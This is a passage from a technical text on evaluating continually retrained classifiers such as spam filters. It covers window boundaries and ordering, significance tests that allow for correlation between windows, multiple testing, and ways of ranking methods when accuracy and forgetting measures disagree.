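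Even with a fixed window length, the evaluator has to decide where the first window starts. Moving every boundary by a day may divide a short wave of spam between two windows or put it all in one. Filat and colleagues propose a score for how much such shifts matter, which they call boundary-profile sensitivity. It doesn't require training a model:

1. Measure how much the data in each window differ from those in the next. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that values have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
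2. Do the same for windows that are further apart.
3. Move each inner boundary at random by up to one day and calculate both sets of distances again.
4. Measure how much each set has changed as a distribution, and combine the two changes:

profile distance = √(0.5 × change in neighboring distances² + 0.5 × change in remote distances²)

5. Repeat this for many random shifts and take the mean.

A high score means that small shifts change the pattern of differences between windows. The average score over the 100 addresses was 0.12 for 9-day windows, 0.08 for 30-day windows and 0.06 for 44-day windows. With all boundaries moved by two days, the averages were 0.12, 0.10 and 0.05.

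By this score, the 44-day cut is the most robust, but it has by far the largest errors. The methods also differ most on this cut, with a gap of 3.9 between the best and worst, compared with 0.9 for the 9-day cut and 0.4 for the 30-day cut. The profile distance between window lengths doesn't predict the results either. The 30-day and 44-day cuts are the most similar pair, at a distance of 0.75, but their errors differ by a factor of more than 2.5. The 9-day and 30-day cuts are further apart, at 0.85, and their errors differ by only about a fifth.

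These results don't support the paper's claim that structural differences predict differences in evaluation. The score can still be used to check something narrower, whether the windows would relate to each other in much the same way if the boundaries moved slightly. It can't be used to check whether another window length would give the same ranking, or whether the errors are large. Filat and colleagues recalculated only the distances after each shift, and the methods would have to be retrained each time to find out whether the score predicts even the effect of small shifts on BWT.

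Long windows also score better almost automatically, because a one-day shift is 11% of a 9-day window but only 2% of a 44-day one. Shifting the boundaries by a fixed share of the window length would be a fairer comparison. Weekly patterns in the traffic may add to the difference. Weekend days make up 22% to 44% of a 9-day window, depending on where it starts, but 27% to 32% of a 44-day one. Using windows of whole weeks would keep this share constant.

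The study used one dataset, three window lengths and four methods, so it can show that how the data is divided into windows may change the ranking of the methods, but not how often this happens or which window length is best.

### Weighting windows equally or by size

If the windows differ in size, the evaluator can either average their scores or pool all the items. Suppose windows 2 to 5 of the running example contain 400, 400, 1,000 and 2,200 e-mails. The frozen learner's mean score is still 72.5%, but its pooled accuracy is 69.2%, because most of the e-mails arrived when it was doing worst.

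A provider that wants to know how many messages its filter will misclassify needs the pooled figure, which weights every e-mail equally. The plain mean weights every window equally, so one huge spam campaign can't dominate it. That makes it better for judging how the filter copes with changing conditions, but it also gives a noisy score from a small window as much weight as a reliable one from a large window.

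Berruz Chungata and colleagues pool their malware results, dividing total correct answers by total test items. Their batches are equal in size, so averaging the batch scores would give the same result. The choice between pooling and averaging matters more for the software flaws that Dou and colleagues studied, where some two-month windows have fewer than 400 disclosures and others more than 2,000. The area under time, a metric used for malware detectors, ignores the number of items in each period. Kan and colleagues therefore advise choosing periods long enough to contain a meaningful number of apps.

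### When the order is artificial

In many experiments, the order of the windows is arbitrary. For example, a network doesn't need to learn to recognize cats before trucks. In such cases, the evaluator can repeat the experiment with different orders and report how much the results vary.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable and Order-robust Continual Learning with Additive Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a measure for this, order-normalized performance disparity:

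disparity of task t = highest final accuracy on task t in any order − lowest final accuracy on task t in any order

They report its mean and maximum over all tasks. For 100 kinds of object in ten tasks, with five orders, they found:

| | Mean accuracy | Mean disparity | Maximum disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each task | 63.8% | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 53.7% | 7.1 | 15.4 |
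| Their own method | 60.7% | 1.8 | 3.4 |

The order can't affect separate networks, so their disparity of 1.0 must come from random variation in training. That variation could also explain most of the new method's 1.8. Disparity, like the range across windows, tends to grow with the number of scores compared, so results are comparable only if they use the same number of orders.

Task order can have a large effect on accuracy. In another of their tests, a network with a simple penalty on parameter changes learned to read house numbers and to classify two collections of photographs. Its final accuracy on the house numbers was 10.7% when it learned them first and 88.4% when it learned them last. The measure is still used. *Merge before Forget* (2025), for example, applies it to language models.

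A few random task sequences may miss the worst cases. Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, divided six classes into three tasks of two and tested all 90 possible sequences. For one method, the easiest and hardest sequences were up to 20 points apart. The usual practice of sampling three random sequences tended to understate the variation, partly because the variance formula they give for it divides by three instead of two, which makes the estimate a third too small on average.

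The 90 sequences are 15 ways of pairing the classes times 6 orders of the pairs, so the 20 points reflect grouping as well as order. Lai and colleagues propose testing three sequences. They use the similarity of classes in neighboring tasks to choose one that should be easy and one that should be hard, and they pick the third at random. Looking for bad cases this way takes little compute, but the standard deviation across the three doesn't estimate the variation between random sequences, because two were chosen to be extreme.

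Task similarity doesn't always have the same effect. When Cao and colleagues moved two similar photograph tasks from next to each other to five positions apart, BWT fell from +2.0 to −0.5 points. In their theory, however, spreading similar tasks out is better under some conditions. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) also finds that the effect of similarity in a simplified linear model depends on whether the tasks are adjacent or far apart.

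### When the order is the calendar

The weeks in a spam filter's stream have only one real order. If the evaluator shuffled them, the filter could train on next year's spam before being tested on this year's, which would break the first TESSERACT rule. Shuffling would also replace gradual drift with random jumps.

The evaluator can still vary how the data are divided into windows. Cheng and Adepeju (2014), in *Modifiable Temporal Unit Problem (MTUP) and Its Effect on Space-Time Cluster Detection*, distinguish three choices: the length of the intervals, their starting point and the total period. They looked for clusters of crime in the London borough of Camden, using daily, weekly and monthly counts. Four clusters of shoplifting appeared at all three scales. For burglary, each scale produced a single cluster, but in a different place. They consider clusters that persist across scales more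 credible.

An evaluator can check whether a comparison of classifiers depends on the choice of windows by repeating it with different ones. With four-week windows, the first can start in week 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives four ways to divide the data. The evaluator runs every method on each division, then repeats the comparison with two-week and eight-week windows. All the divisions should cover the same total period. Some datasets make it easy to vary the window length, such as *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of Android malware that comes in monthly and yearly versions. If one method leads in every division, the choice of boundaries is unlikely to explain its lead. However, the divisions share almost all their data, so their agreement doesn't show that the method would also lead on another stream.

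If the best-scoring method changes with the window length, an operator should give most weight to results from the length that matches the real update schedule. An operator who retrains a filter once a month should test it with monthly updates, even if another method would do better with weekly ones. A public benchmark has no update schedule to match, so it should include results for several window lengths.

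For models that are never retrained, changing the windows takes almost no computing, because only the averages change. Kan and colleagues scored their two malware detectors by both year and quarter. Drebin scored higher for 2015 as a whole, but DeepDrebin had already overtaken it in the last quarter, by 0.67 to 0.62.

When the models keep training, the evaluator can choose the test windows independently of the update schedule. They might score every model on the same fixed weekly test sets, whether it trains every week or every two months, and report forgetting by age in days instead of updates. The scores then measure the same thing under every schedule, so differences between them reflect how the schedules affect the model.

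## Testing whether one method beats another across many windows

In the running example, newest-only beats replay by an average of 1.75 points on next-window performance. With only four windows, that lead could be luck. A significance test estimates the p-value, which is the probability that luck alone would produce a lead at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Researchers usually call a lead significant if the p-value is below 5%.

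The test should use paired differences, which means subtracting one method's score from the other's in each window. A hard window lowers both scores, so its difficulty mostly cancels out. Newest-only leads replay by 0, 3, 2 and 2 points in the four windows.

A longer stream is better for comparing the tests. Suppose an operator runs two spam filters, A and B, on the same mail for two years and retrains both every month. A's lead in next-month accuracy averages 1.0 point over the 24 months, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points.

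### Why 24 windows are not 24 independent trials

Each monthly difference tends to resemble the one before it, but the simplest tests assume that all 24 are independent. The March and April versions of a filter share most of their training data, so if A has an unusually good model in March, it probably still has one in April. Drift is also often gradual, and a wave of spam that suits A may last for several months.

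The lag-one correlation measures this resemblance. It is the correlation between each difference and the one a month later, and in this example it is 0.5.

### One final model in every term

Another problem with the backward drop is that every term uses the final model. Suppose replay's last update had lowered its scores by 5 points on every earlier window. Its four drops would have been 7, 7, 6 and 6 instead of 2, 2, 1 and 1. The mean would have risen from 1.5 to 6.5, but the spread between windows would have stayed the same. In a test that estimates uncertainty from that spread, this one bad update would look like strong evidence of forgetting.

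If the luck of the last update moves all the terms together with variance v, and the remaining variation in each term is independent with variance w, then:

variance of the mean drop = v + w/(T−1)

More windows reduce only the second part. To reduce the first, the evaluator needs more than one final model. The accuracy matrix already contains some, because the stream could have ended after any update:

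| Backward drop if the stream ends after | Newest-only | Replay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update 2 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Update 3 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 10.5 |
| Update 4 | 12.3 | 1.0 | 11.3 |
| Update 5 | 14.25 | 1.5 | 12.75 |

Replay forgets less at all four end dates, so its advantage doesn't depend on one lucky update. The four results aren't independent, though, because the models after updates 4 and 5 share most of their training. On a long stream, end dates six months apart are more informative than neighboring ones.

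The drop at a fixed age also avoids the problem, because it uses a different later model for each window. Newest-only has lost 8, 7, 5 and 6 points on windows 1 to 4 one update after training on each, and replay has lost 1 point on each. A single bad update can raise only one of these four drops, and it may lower the next one, which is measured from the bad model's score.

The other remedy is to repeat the whole history with different random seeds. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as a network's initial parameters, the order of the training items and which old items replay keeps. If the last update went badly by chance, most other seeds will give a better final model. But an odd last window may cause the same drop in performance with every seed, and only ending the history earlier would show that the window was the cause. It is therefore worth varying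 both the seed and the end date.

With several seeds, the evaluator should average the differences within each window and then test those averages. Pooling all the differences instead is a serious mistake. Five seeds and 24 months give 120 differences, but they aren't independent, because all five runs used the same spam in the same months. If the runs gave identical results, pooling would raise the t statistic described below from 2.45 to 5.48 without adding any information.

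### McNemar's test on the same items

McNemar's test compares two classifiers item by item. Let a be the number of items that only the first gets wrong, and b the number that only the second gets wrong. Then:

M = (a − b)² / (a + b)

If the two filters are equally accurate and the items are independent, M exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Suppose that, out of 1,000 e-mails, A alone misclassifies 40 and B alone misclassifies 60. Then M is 20²/100 = 4.0, so A's lead of 2 percentage points is just significant. E-mails that both filters get right or both get wrong don't affect M, which makes the test more sensitive than comparing two separate accuracies.

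On a long stream, it becomes too sensitive for most purposes. If two filters disagree about 10% of a million e-mails, a lead of 0.07 points is significant. Bifet, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Online Evaluation of Big Data Stream Classifiers*, showed how misleading this can be. They compared random forests, which are randomized collections of decision trees, with other random forests that differed only in their seeds. They used 13 real and artificial streams, and ran ten copies of each classifier in parallel on different selections of the items. A sound test at the 5% level should have found a difference in about 5% of these comparisons. They also altered 5% of one classifier's predictions at random, to see how often each test found a real difference:

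| How often the test found a difference | Only the seed differs | One classifier made worse |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test | 42–80% | 56–94% |
| Sign test | 9–12% | 44–83% |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | 10–19% | 51–84% |

The ranges cover six ways of dividing the items between training and testing. The sign test counts how many of the ten pairs of copies each classifier wins. The Wilcoxon test also accounts for the size of the differences by ranking them and adding up the ranks of the wins and losses separately.

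Two forests grown from different seeds are different models, and one is usually slightly more accurate. With enough items, McNemar's test correctly detects this difference, even though it arose by chance. The test therefore suits an operator choosing which of two trained filters to install today, but not one choosing a method to retrain for years, because the next retraining may reverse the difference.

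Bifet and colleagues suggest that the other two tests still gave too many false positives because the ten copies shared data and so weren't independent. For the sign test, the reason may simply be that the threshold was too low. Their worked example counts eight wins out of ten as significant, but two equally good classifiers will produce a result at least that lopsided 10.9% of the time even in independent trials, which matches the 9–12% they observed. A table in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) requires nine wins. The threshold Bifet and colleagues quote for the Wilcoxon test is correct, so dependence is a more plausible explanation there.

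They recommend applying the Wilcoxon test to ten copies of each classifier, with each item used to train about two thirds of the copies and test the rest. This also works for classifiers that make no random choices, where changing the seed has no effect. Training each copy on a separate tenth of the stream worked worst, because models trained on so little data were harder to tell apart. In all versions, however, the ten copies go through the same history, so they can't show how the comparison would turn out in other months.

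### The t-test and the effective number of windows

The paired t-test uses windows as its unit instead of items. It divides the mean difference by its standard error:

t = mean / (standard deviation / √n)

For the two spam filters, t = 1.0 / (2.0/√24) = 2.45. With 24 independent differences, a t above 2.07 is significant at the 5% level, so A seems to be better. The 95% interval for A's true lead is 0.2 to 1.8 points.

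This result depends on the months being independent. If the correlation is r between neighboring months, r² between months two apart, r³ between months three apart and so on, the average is only as reliable as an average of fewer independent months:

effective number of windows = n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

With r = 0.5, the 24 months carry about as much information as 24 × 0.5/1.5 = 8 independent months. The standard error rises from 0.41 to 0.71 points, and t falls to 1.41, below the rough threshold of 2.36 for significance at the 5% level. The 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 2.7 points, so the data are consistent with B being slightly better.

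In a long series with this correlation, the naive test gives a significant result for equally good methods about 26% of the time instead of 5%. If A's lead and the other figures stayed the same, the operator would need about four and a half years of monthly results for the lead to be significant at the 5% level.

The effective number of eight is uncertain. An estimate of r from 24 months has a standard error of about 0.18, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85, which would put the effective number anywhere from 18 down to 2. The effective number also depends on the correlation at longer lags. If only neighboring months were correlated, it would be 12 and t would be 1.73.

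With few windows, the result can also depend on a seemingly harmless choice, such as whether to include the first window. Newest-only leads replay by 0, 3, 2 and 2, which gives a t of 2.78, short of the 3.18 required. The first lead is zero only because the two learners have had the same training up to then. Without it, t is 7.0, well above the 4.30 required for three windows. Leaving it out is reasonable, but the evaluator should decide this before seeing the results. Because the three remaining leads are so similar, the standard error is also probably an underestimate.

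### The Diebold–Mariano test

Economists have long had the same problem when they compare forecasts. The test that Diebold and Mariano introduced in 1995 replaces the ordinary variance with a long-run variance V, which includes the correlations between periods. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, describe several versions of it and provide software for them. All have the form:

DM = mean difference / √(V/n), where V = c₀ + 2 × Σ k_j × c_j

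Here c₀ is the ordinary variance of the differences, c_j is the covariance between differences j periods apart, and k_j is a weight. If the covariances are positive, V is larger than c₀, so a given mean difference is less likely to be statistically significant. The test doesn't require the correlations to follow a particular pattern, but it assumes that the mean and the correlations stay the same over time.

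The original version of the test can mislead people testing classifiers. For forecasts made h periods ahead, it gives full weight to the covariances up to h − 1 periods apart and leaves out the rest. Next-window performance has h = 1, so the test includes no covariances and is almost identical to the naive t-test. If labels arrive two windows late, h is 3 and the test includes two covariances.

The abrupt cutoff can also make V negative. If the test includes only the first covariance and the estimated lag-one correlation is −0.6, V is 1 + 2(−0.6) = −0.2 times the ordinary variance. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that negative values can occur frequently when forecasts reach several periods ahead and the sample is small.

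Bartlett weights, a common alternative, decrease in a straight line, with k_j = 1 − j/M for lags below M. V then can't be negative, but the evaluator has to choose M. The default in Shin and Schor's software is 1.3 × √n, rounded up, which is 7 for 24 months. Because V is only an estimate and may be too low, Shin and Schor also use a stricter threshold than the usual 1.96, about 2.85 for n = 24 and M = 7. These are called fixed-smoothing tests.

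An even simpler version divides the stream into a few long blocks, averages the differences within each block, and applies an ordinary t-test to the averages. Correlations between neighboring months then matter only where two blocks meet.

If the correlations in the spam example follow the pattern 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, the tests give these results:

| Test | Statistic | Needed for 5% significance |
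|---|---|---|
| Naive t-test | 2.45 | 2.07 |
| Original Diebold–Mariano test, h = 1 | 2.5 | 1.96 |
| t-test with eight effective months | 1.41 | 2.36 |
| Bartlett weights, M = 7, fixed smoothing | 1.6 | 2.85 |
| t-test on four half-year averages | 1.6 | 3.18 |

Only the two tests that ignore the correlations find a significant lead.

Shin and Schor checked the error rates by simulation. With 75 periods, forecasts 12 periods ahead and no real difference, the original test wrongly found a difference 16% of the time. Using Bartlett weights with a small M and the usual threshold of 1.96 lowered the rate to about 13%. A larger M lowered it only to 12% with the same threshold, but to 5% with the stricter threshold.

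The choice of test can also change the conclusion on real data. Shin and Schor used 40 quarters of data to compare professional forecasters' estimates of current US growth with a simple rule that assumes no change. The professionals were significantly better under the three standard versions of the test, but not under any of the fixed-smoothing versions. With Bartlett weights and the stricter thresholds, the result was significant only when M was 3 or less. Shin and Schor recommend trying a range of values for M and being cautious if the conclusion changes.

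A nonsignificant result doesn't show that two methods are equally good. In the same simulations, when one forecast really was better, the tests detected this 5% to 13% of the time with 75 periods, after adjustment for their different false-positive rates. With 1,000 periods, most detected it more than half the time. Averaging over blocks made the test less likely to detect a real difference in long series. With only two blocks and forecasts one period ahead, it detected the difference 19% of the time, compared with 81% for the Bartlett version.

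### When the lead keeps growing

All these tests work badly if the differences have a strong trend or very persistent swings. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, found that the Diebold–Mariano test becomes less able to detect real differences as the dependence between successive differences grows. Beyond a certain point, it cannot distinguish real differences from chance, and it may often give a significant result when no difference exists.

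They warn that this is most likely when a good forecast is compared with a crude benchmark, because the benchmark's errors tend to persist. As a result, showing that a method beats a poor competitor can be harder than showing that it beats a good one.

Newest-only leads the frozen learner, which has not been updated since window 1, by 0, 9, 12 and 18 points on successive windows. The average lead is 9.75 points, but t is only 2.60 because the test treats the steady growth in the lead as noise. Against replay, newest-only has an average lead of just 1.75 points, but t is 2.78. The test therefore gives stronger evidence that newest-only beats replay than that it beats the frozen learner.

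Coroneo and Iacone suggest first using a unit-root test to check whether the differences between the two methods wander without returning to a fixed mean. A plot of the differences is often enough. If one method's lead grows in every window, its size at several dates is more informative than a test of its average.

### The moving-block bootstrap

The tests above are designed for averages. An evaluator may also want an interval for the difference between two methods' worst windows, or for a ratio such as kappa-temporal. The moving-block bootstrap can often provide one by reusing the observed windows:

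1. Choose a block length L, such as six months.
2. Pick runs of L consecutive months at random, with repeats allowed, until there are as many months as in the original series. Use the same months for both methods.
3. Calculate the statistic from this artificial series.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Keeping neighboring months together preserves most of the correlation between them. With L = 1, the procedure would treat the months as independent. With L = 6 and the correlations assumed above, the interval for A's lead would be roughly −0.2 to 2.2 points. This interval is probably too narrow, because the procedure breaks the correlation wherever two blocks join.

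Longer blocks reduce that problem, but there are fewer to choose from. For monthly AUC in the mortgage study, Xu used 12-month blocks on series of 144 and 116 months. A 24-month series has only 13 possible 12-month blocks, and each artificial series would consist of just two. Coroneo and Iacone cite simulations suggesting that the bootstrap is reliable only if the dependence isn't too strong for the length of the series.

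Extreme values need extra care, because no window in the artificial series can be worse than the worst one observed. The bootstrap also doesn't solve the main problem with the backward drop. Resampling the earlier windows changes which drops are averaged, but they all still come from the same final model.

### Rank tests for several methods

To compare more than two classifiers, many researchers follow Demšar, who recommends the Friedman test. For each of N datasets, the evaluator ranks the k methods from 1 for the best to k for the worst. If R_j is the average rank of method j, the Friedman statistic is:

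χ² = 12N / [k(k+1)] × [Σ R_j² − k(k+1)²/4]

A large value means that at least some methods differ. The Nemenyi test then compares them in pairs. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference:

CD = q × √[k(k+1) / (6N)]

The constant q increases with the number of methods to correct for comparing more pairs. At the 5% significance level, it is 2.57 for four methods and 2.73 for five.

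Demšar's example compares four versions of a decision-tree program on 14 datasets. Their average ranks were 3.14, 2.00, 2.89 and 1.96. The Friedman statistic of 9.28 was significant, but the best and worst average ranks differed by only 1.18, less than the critical difference of 1.25. The tests therefore showed that the versions differed but could not identify which ones.

Demšar prefers ranks because scores from unrelated datasets are hard to compare. A lead of 2 points may be trivial on one dataset and impressive on another, and one extreme result can dominate an average. These objections are weaker for windows of one stream, where a point of accuracy means much the same every month. Ranks also discard the size of each difference, which is useful information in a single stream. If one filter loses to another by 0.1 points in 13 months and wins by 10 points in 11 months, it still gets the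 worse average rank.

The more serious difficulty is that the tests require independent datasets. If an evaluator uses windows instead, N depends on how finely they divide the stream. With five methods and the same two years of data, the critical difference is 1.2 for 24 monthly windows but 0.6 for 104 weekly ones. With only eight independent windows, it would be 2.2, and average ranks range only from 1 to 5.

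The same problem limits another of Demšar's arguments. He points out that if one algorithm beats another on all of 1,000 datasets, the result is convincing even if no single win is significant, because nobody is lucky 1,000 times in a row. This holds for independent datasets, but a filter may win in 24 consecutive months because of one lucky early model whose advantage persisted through every later update.

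When comparing several methods on one stream, it is safer to compare them in pairs, using a test that allows for correlation between windows, and then correct for the number of pairs. Rank tests are more useful when the evaluator has many separate streams.

### Looking again as new windows arrive

An operator who compares two filters on live data will probably look at the results every month. If they run a 5% test each time and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14% after five equally spaced looks and 25% after twenty, even with independent data.

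If the number of looks is fixed in advance, the operator can divide the 5% among them, so that each of 24 monthly looks needs a p-value of 0.2% or less. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) uses confidence sequences, which work even when the number isn't fixed. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each point in time, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true difference between the methods. The operator can look as often as they like and stop whenever the interval excludes zero.

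The method makes no assumption that conditions stay the same, so drift doesn't invalidate it. It does require scores with known limits. For accuracy, each item's score is 0 or 1, so the difference between two classifiers is −1, 0 or 1. In the simplest version, the interval after n items extends this far on each side of the observed difference:

half-width = √[(n + ρ) × ln((n + ρ) / (α²ρ))] / n

Here α is 0.05, and ρ is a constant that the evaluator fixes in advance to make the interval narrowest at a chosen n. With 24,000 e-mails, the half-width can be as small as 2.0 points, versus 1.3 for a single look under the same worst-case assumption about the variance. A refined version uses the observed variance, which brings the half-width below 1 point if the filters disagree about only a tenth of the e-mails.

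The sequence needs many observations. If the operator enters 24 monthly accuracies instead of 24,000 individual results, n is 24 and the half-width is about 62 points, which is too wide to be useful.

Using individual items doesn't remove the dependence. Choe and Ramdas define the true lead as the average of the leads one could have expected at each step, given everything that had already happened. If one message arrives in 200 copies and only A recognizes it, nearly all 200 results count toward A's true lead. The interval correctly describes how A has done so far, but the operator can't conclude from it whether A would have led without that message or will lead next year.

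Choe and Ramdas tested the method on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. They compared win probabilities from the website FiveThirtyEight with those implied by betting odds, using the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of a probability. The odds were better by 0.0006 to 0.0027, a tiny but significant difference. In a comparison of rain forecasts for Brussels, one forecasting method was significantly better by 2012, but the difference was not significant from late 2012 to late 2015. It was significant again from 2016. An operator who stopped at the first significant result would have missed these changes.

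Some sequential tests check the claim that a method is never better than its rival at any step, so rejecting that claim shows only that the method was better at some step. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a forecaster who is much worse from Monday to Saturday and slightly better on Sundays. A sensitive test would eventually reject the claim that this forecaster is never better, and readers could easily mistake that for evidence that it is better overall. Choe and Ramdas's own method compares the forecasters' average performance up to each date.

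If labels arrive late, the evaluator has to consider what information each filter had when it made its prediction. Choe and Ramdas offer more cautious tests for this case, but say a confidence sequence for it remains difficult to construct.

### Many methods and many measures

Five methods form ten pairs, so testing every pair on three measures takes 30 tests. At the 5% level, an average of 1.5 of these tests will be significant even if no real differences exist. This average holds even though the tests share the same data and so aren't independent. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 79%.

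The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.17%. In a t-test on 24 independent months, t would have to exceed about 3.6 instead of 2.07. Holm's procedure gives the same protection and can find more differences:

1. Sort the p-values of the m tests from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1), and so on.
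3. Stop at the first one that is too large. Only the differences before it are significant.

Demšar uses Holm's procedure to compare three modified versions of the decision-tree program with the original. The p-values were 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607, and the limits were 0.017, 0.025 and 0.050, so two versions were significantly better than the original. The Nemenyi test had found no significant difference between any pair in the same data because it corrected for all six pairwise comparisons instead of only three.

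Running fewer tests can make real differences much easier to detect. Someone who only wants to know whether a new method beats four existing ones on next-window performance needs 4 tests, not 30, which raises the strictest significance limit from 0.17% to 1.25%. The evaluator has to choose the tests before seeing the results, because picking the most favorable measure afterwards amounts to testing them all.

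Some tests also add no separate evidence. For example, learning accuracy and BWT together determine final average accuracy, so a test on final average accuracy adds no separate evidence if the other two are also tested. Some multiple testing goes unreported. An evaluator who tries three window lengths, four end dates and five seeds has 60 possible comparisons for every pair of methods. Reporting only the best of them can make equally good methods look different, even if the paper contains just one test.

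### One stream or many

Even a perfect test on one stream supports only a claim about that stream. Filter A may beat B at one mail provider because that provider receives a lot of one kind of spam. More months and seeds make the estimate for this provider more precise, but they don't show how much the lead varies between providers. That estimate may be all the provider's operator needs, if the future resembles the past. A paper that recommends A for spam filtering in general needs results from several providers.

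To test the broader claim, the evaluator averages the difference between the methods over all windows and seeds in each stream, then tests the resulting per-stream differences. Correlations between windows no longer distort the test, because each stream contributes only one number. The backward drop is also easier to test, because each stream has its own final model.

The sample is then usually very small. Suppose A's average leads over B at six providers are 1.0, 2.2, −0.4, 1.6, 0.8 and 2.0 points:

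| Test on six streams | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | mean lead 1.2, t = 3.1 | 0.03 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | the only loss is the smallest difference | 0.06 |
| Sign test | five wins, one loss | 0.22 |

The t-test uses the most information from the data, but it assumes that the differences between providers follow a normal distribution, and six values are too few to check this. The other two tests avoid this assumption but are less likely to detect a real difference. With five streams, neither could reach the 5% level even if A did better on all of them, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625.

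The streams also have to be reasonably independent. Ten mailboxes at one company receive much of the same spam, so they count as far fewer than ten streams. Of the 13 streams that Bifet and colleagues used, five came from the same artificial generator with different settings. A method that suits that generator could win on all five for the same reason. For a claim about spam filters, data from six unrelated providers would be better evidence than data from a hundred mailboxes at one provider.

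## Ranking methods when the measures disagree

A significance test can show that a difference on one measure is probably real. It can't choose between methods that each win on a different measure, as the three learners do in the running example:

| | Newest-only | Replay | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-window performance | 82.25 | 80.5 | 72.5 |
| Backward drop | 14.25 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Final average accuracy | 79.4 | 86.2 | 76.0 |
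| Standard deviation of next-window scores | 1.7 | 1.0 | 6.0 |

Newest-only leads on next-window performance, frozen on the backward drop, and replay on the other two. The operator can install only one of them.

### Dominance

One method dominates another if it is no worse on any measure and better on at least one. The operator can then discard the dominated method without deciding which measure matters most.

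None of the three learners dominates another here, but frozen is undominated only because its backward drop is 0. If the evaluator replaces the drop with the final model's mean accuracy on windows 1 to 4, replay scores 86.0 and frozen scores 78.5, so replay dominates frozen.

Dominance becomes rarer with every measure the evaluator adds. If two methods are equally good and each measure independently has an even chance of favoring either one, the chance that one method dominates the other is 1 in 8 with four measures and 1 in 64 with seven. Dominance is even rarer when the measures trade off against each other.

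A trivial difference can also prevent one method from dominating another. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues scored five methods on seven criteria, and none dominated another. Learning without Forgetting had an accuracy of 0.53, compared with 0.38 for the newest-only learner, and forgot far less. The two tied on four other criteria, and Learning without Forgetting scored lower only on computing efficiency, at 0.443 to 0.449. An evaluator can treat such small differences as ties, but should set the margins before seeing the results.

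### Weighted scores

A composite score always produces a ranking. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues put all seven criteria on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher being better, and add them up:

score = Σ w_k × c_k, where c_k is the score on criterion k and the weights w_k add up to 1

Four of the criteria come from the accuracy matrix. They are the mean of the entries on and below the diagonal, the mean of those above it, remembering, and positive backward transfer. The other three concern resources. Model-size efficiency falls as the network grows, storage efficiency falls as the learner keeps a larger share of the stream's data, and computing efficiency falls as each update requires more operations.

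Of the three sets of weights tried, the second and third both give 40% to accuracy and 20% to storage, but the second gives more weight to remembering and the third gives more to computing.

| | Accuracy | Equal weights | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without Forgetting | 0.53 | 0.577 | 0.655 | 0.603 |
| Newest-only | 0.38 | 0.514 | 0.553 | 0.531 |
| Retraining on all data | 0.72 | 0.513 | 0.622 | 0.537 |
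| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.59 | 0.489 | 0.645 | 0.582 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 0.58 | 0.486 | 0.637 | 0.577 |

With equal weights, newest-only ranks second, just ahead of full retraining, which is almost twice as accurate. With the other two sets of weights, newest-only ranks last. Learning without Forgetting ranks first with all three sets, but not if accuracy gets 70% of the weight and the other criteria get 5% each. Full retraining then ranks first with a score of 0.649, and elastic weight consolidation ranks second with 0.557.

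Every set of weights, including equal weights, implies a rate of exchange between the measures. Here, equal weights make ten points of accuracy worth the same as storing an extra tenth of the data. Few operators would agree to that rate. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, estimate that storing the whole CLEAR benchmark costs at most six cents a month, while one training run on it costs about $100.

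If the evaluator scales each measure so that the worst method in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1, adding a method can also reverse the order of two others whose results haven't changed. Suppose next-window performance has a weight of 0.6 and the backward drop 0.4. If the evaluator compares just newest-only and replay, newest-only scores 0.6 and replay 0.4. Adding frozen leaves newest-only at 0.6 but raises replay to 0.85, because replay is close to the best on both measures. The fixed scales of Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues avoid this reversal.

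A composite of just two measures needs no scaling if both are in percentage points:

score = next-window performance − w × backward drop

Newest-only ranks first if w is below 0.14, replay ranks first between 0.14 and 5.3, and frozen ranks first above 5.3. The right value of w is hard to determine because users never experience a backward drop as such.

### Weighting accuracy by how often old data return

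A weight is easier to choose if it stands for something the operator can estimate. Let q be the share of future inputs that resemble earlier windows, while the rest resemble the next window. Then:

expected accuracy = (1 − q) × next-window performance + q × mean final accuracy on earlier windows

The final models' mean accuracy on windows 1 to 4 is 76.5 for newest-only, 86.0 for replay and 78.5 for frozen, which gives:

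| Share of old inputs (q) | Newest-only | Replay | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.3 | 80.5 | 72.5 |
| 10% | 81.7 | 81.1 | 73.1 |
| 20% | 81.1 | 81.6 | 73.7 |
| 50% | 79.4 | 83.3 | 75.5 |
| 100% | 76.5 | 86.0 | 78.5 |

Replay overtakes newest-only once q exceeds about 16%. Frozen never wins, because replay is better on both old and new data.

This formula uses levels of accuracy because those are what users experience. If two filters both classify 80% of last December's e-mails correctly, they serve users equally well, even if one used to get 95% right and the other never did better than 80%. The difference matters to the engineer, because the first filter needs protection against forgetting, while the second needs to learn better. Levels are therefore the right basis for choosing a method, and drops in accuracy help to find out what is wrong with it.

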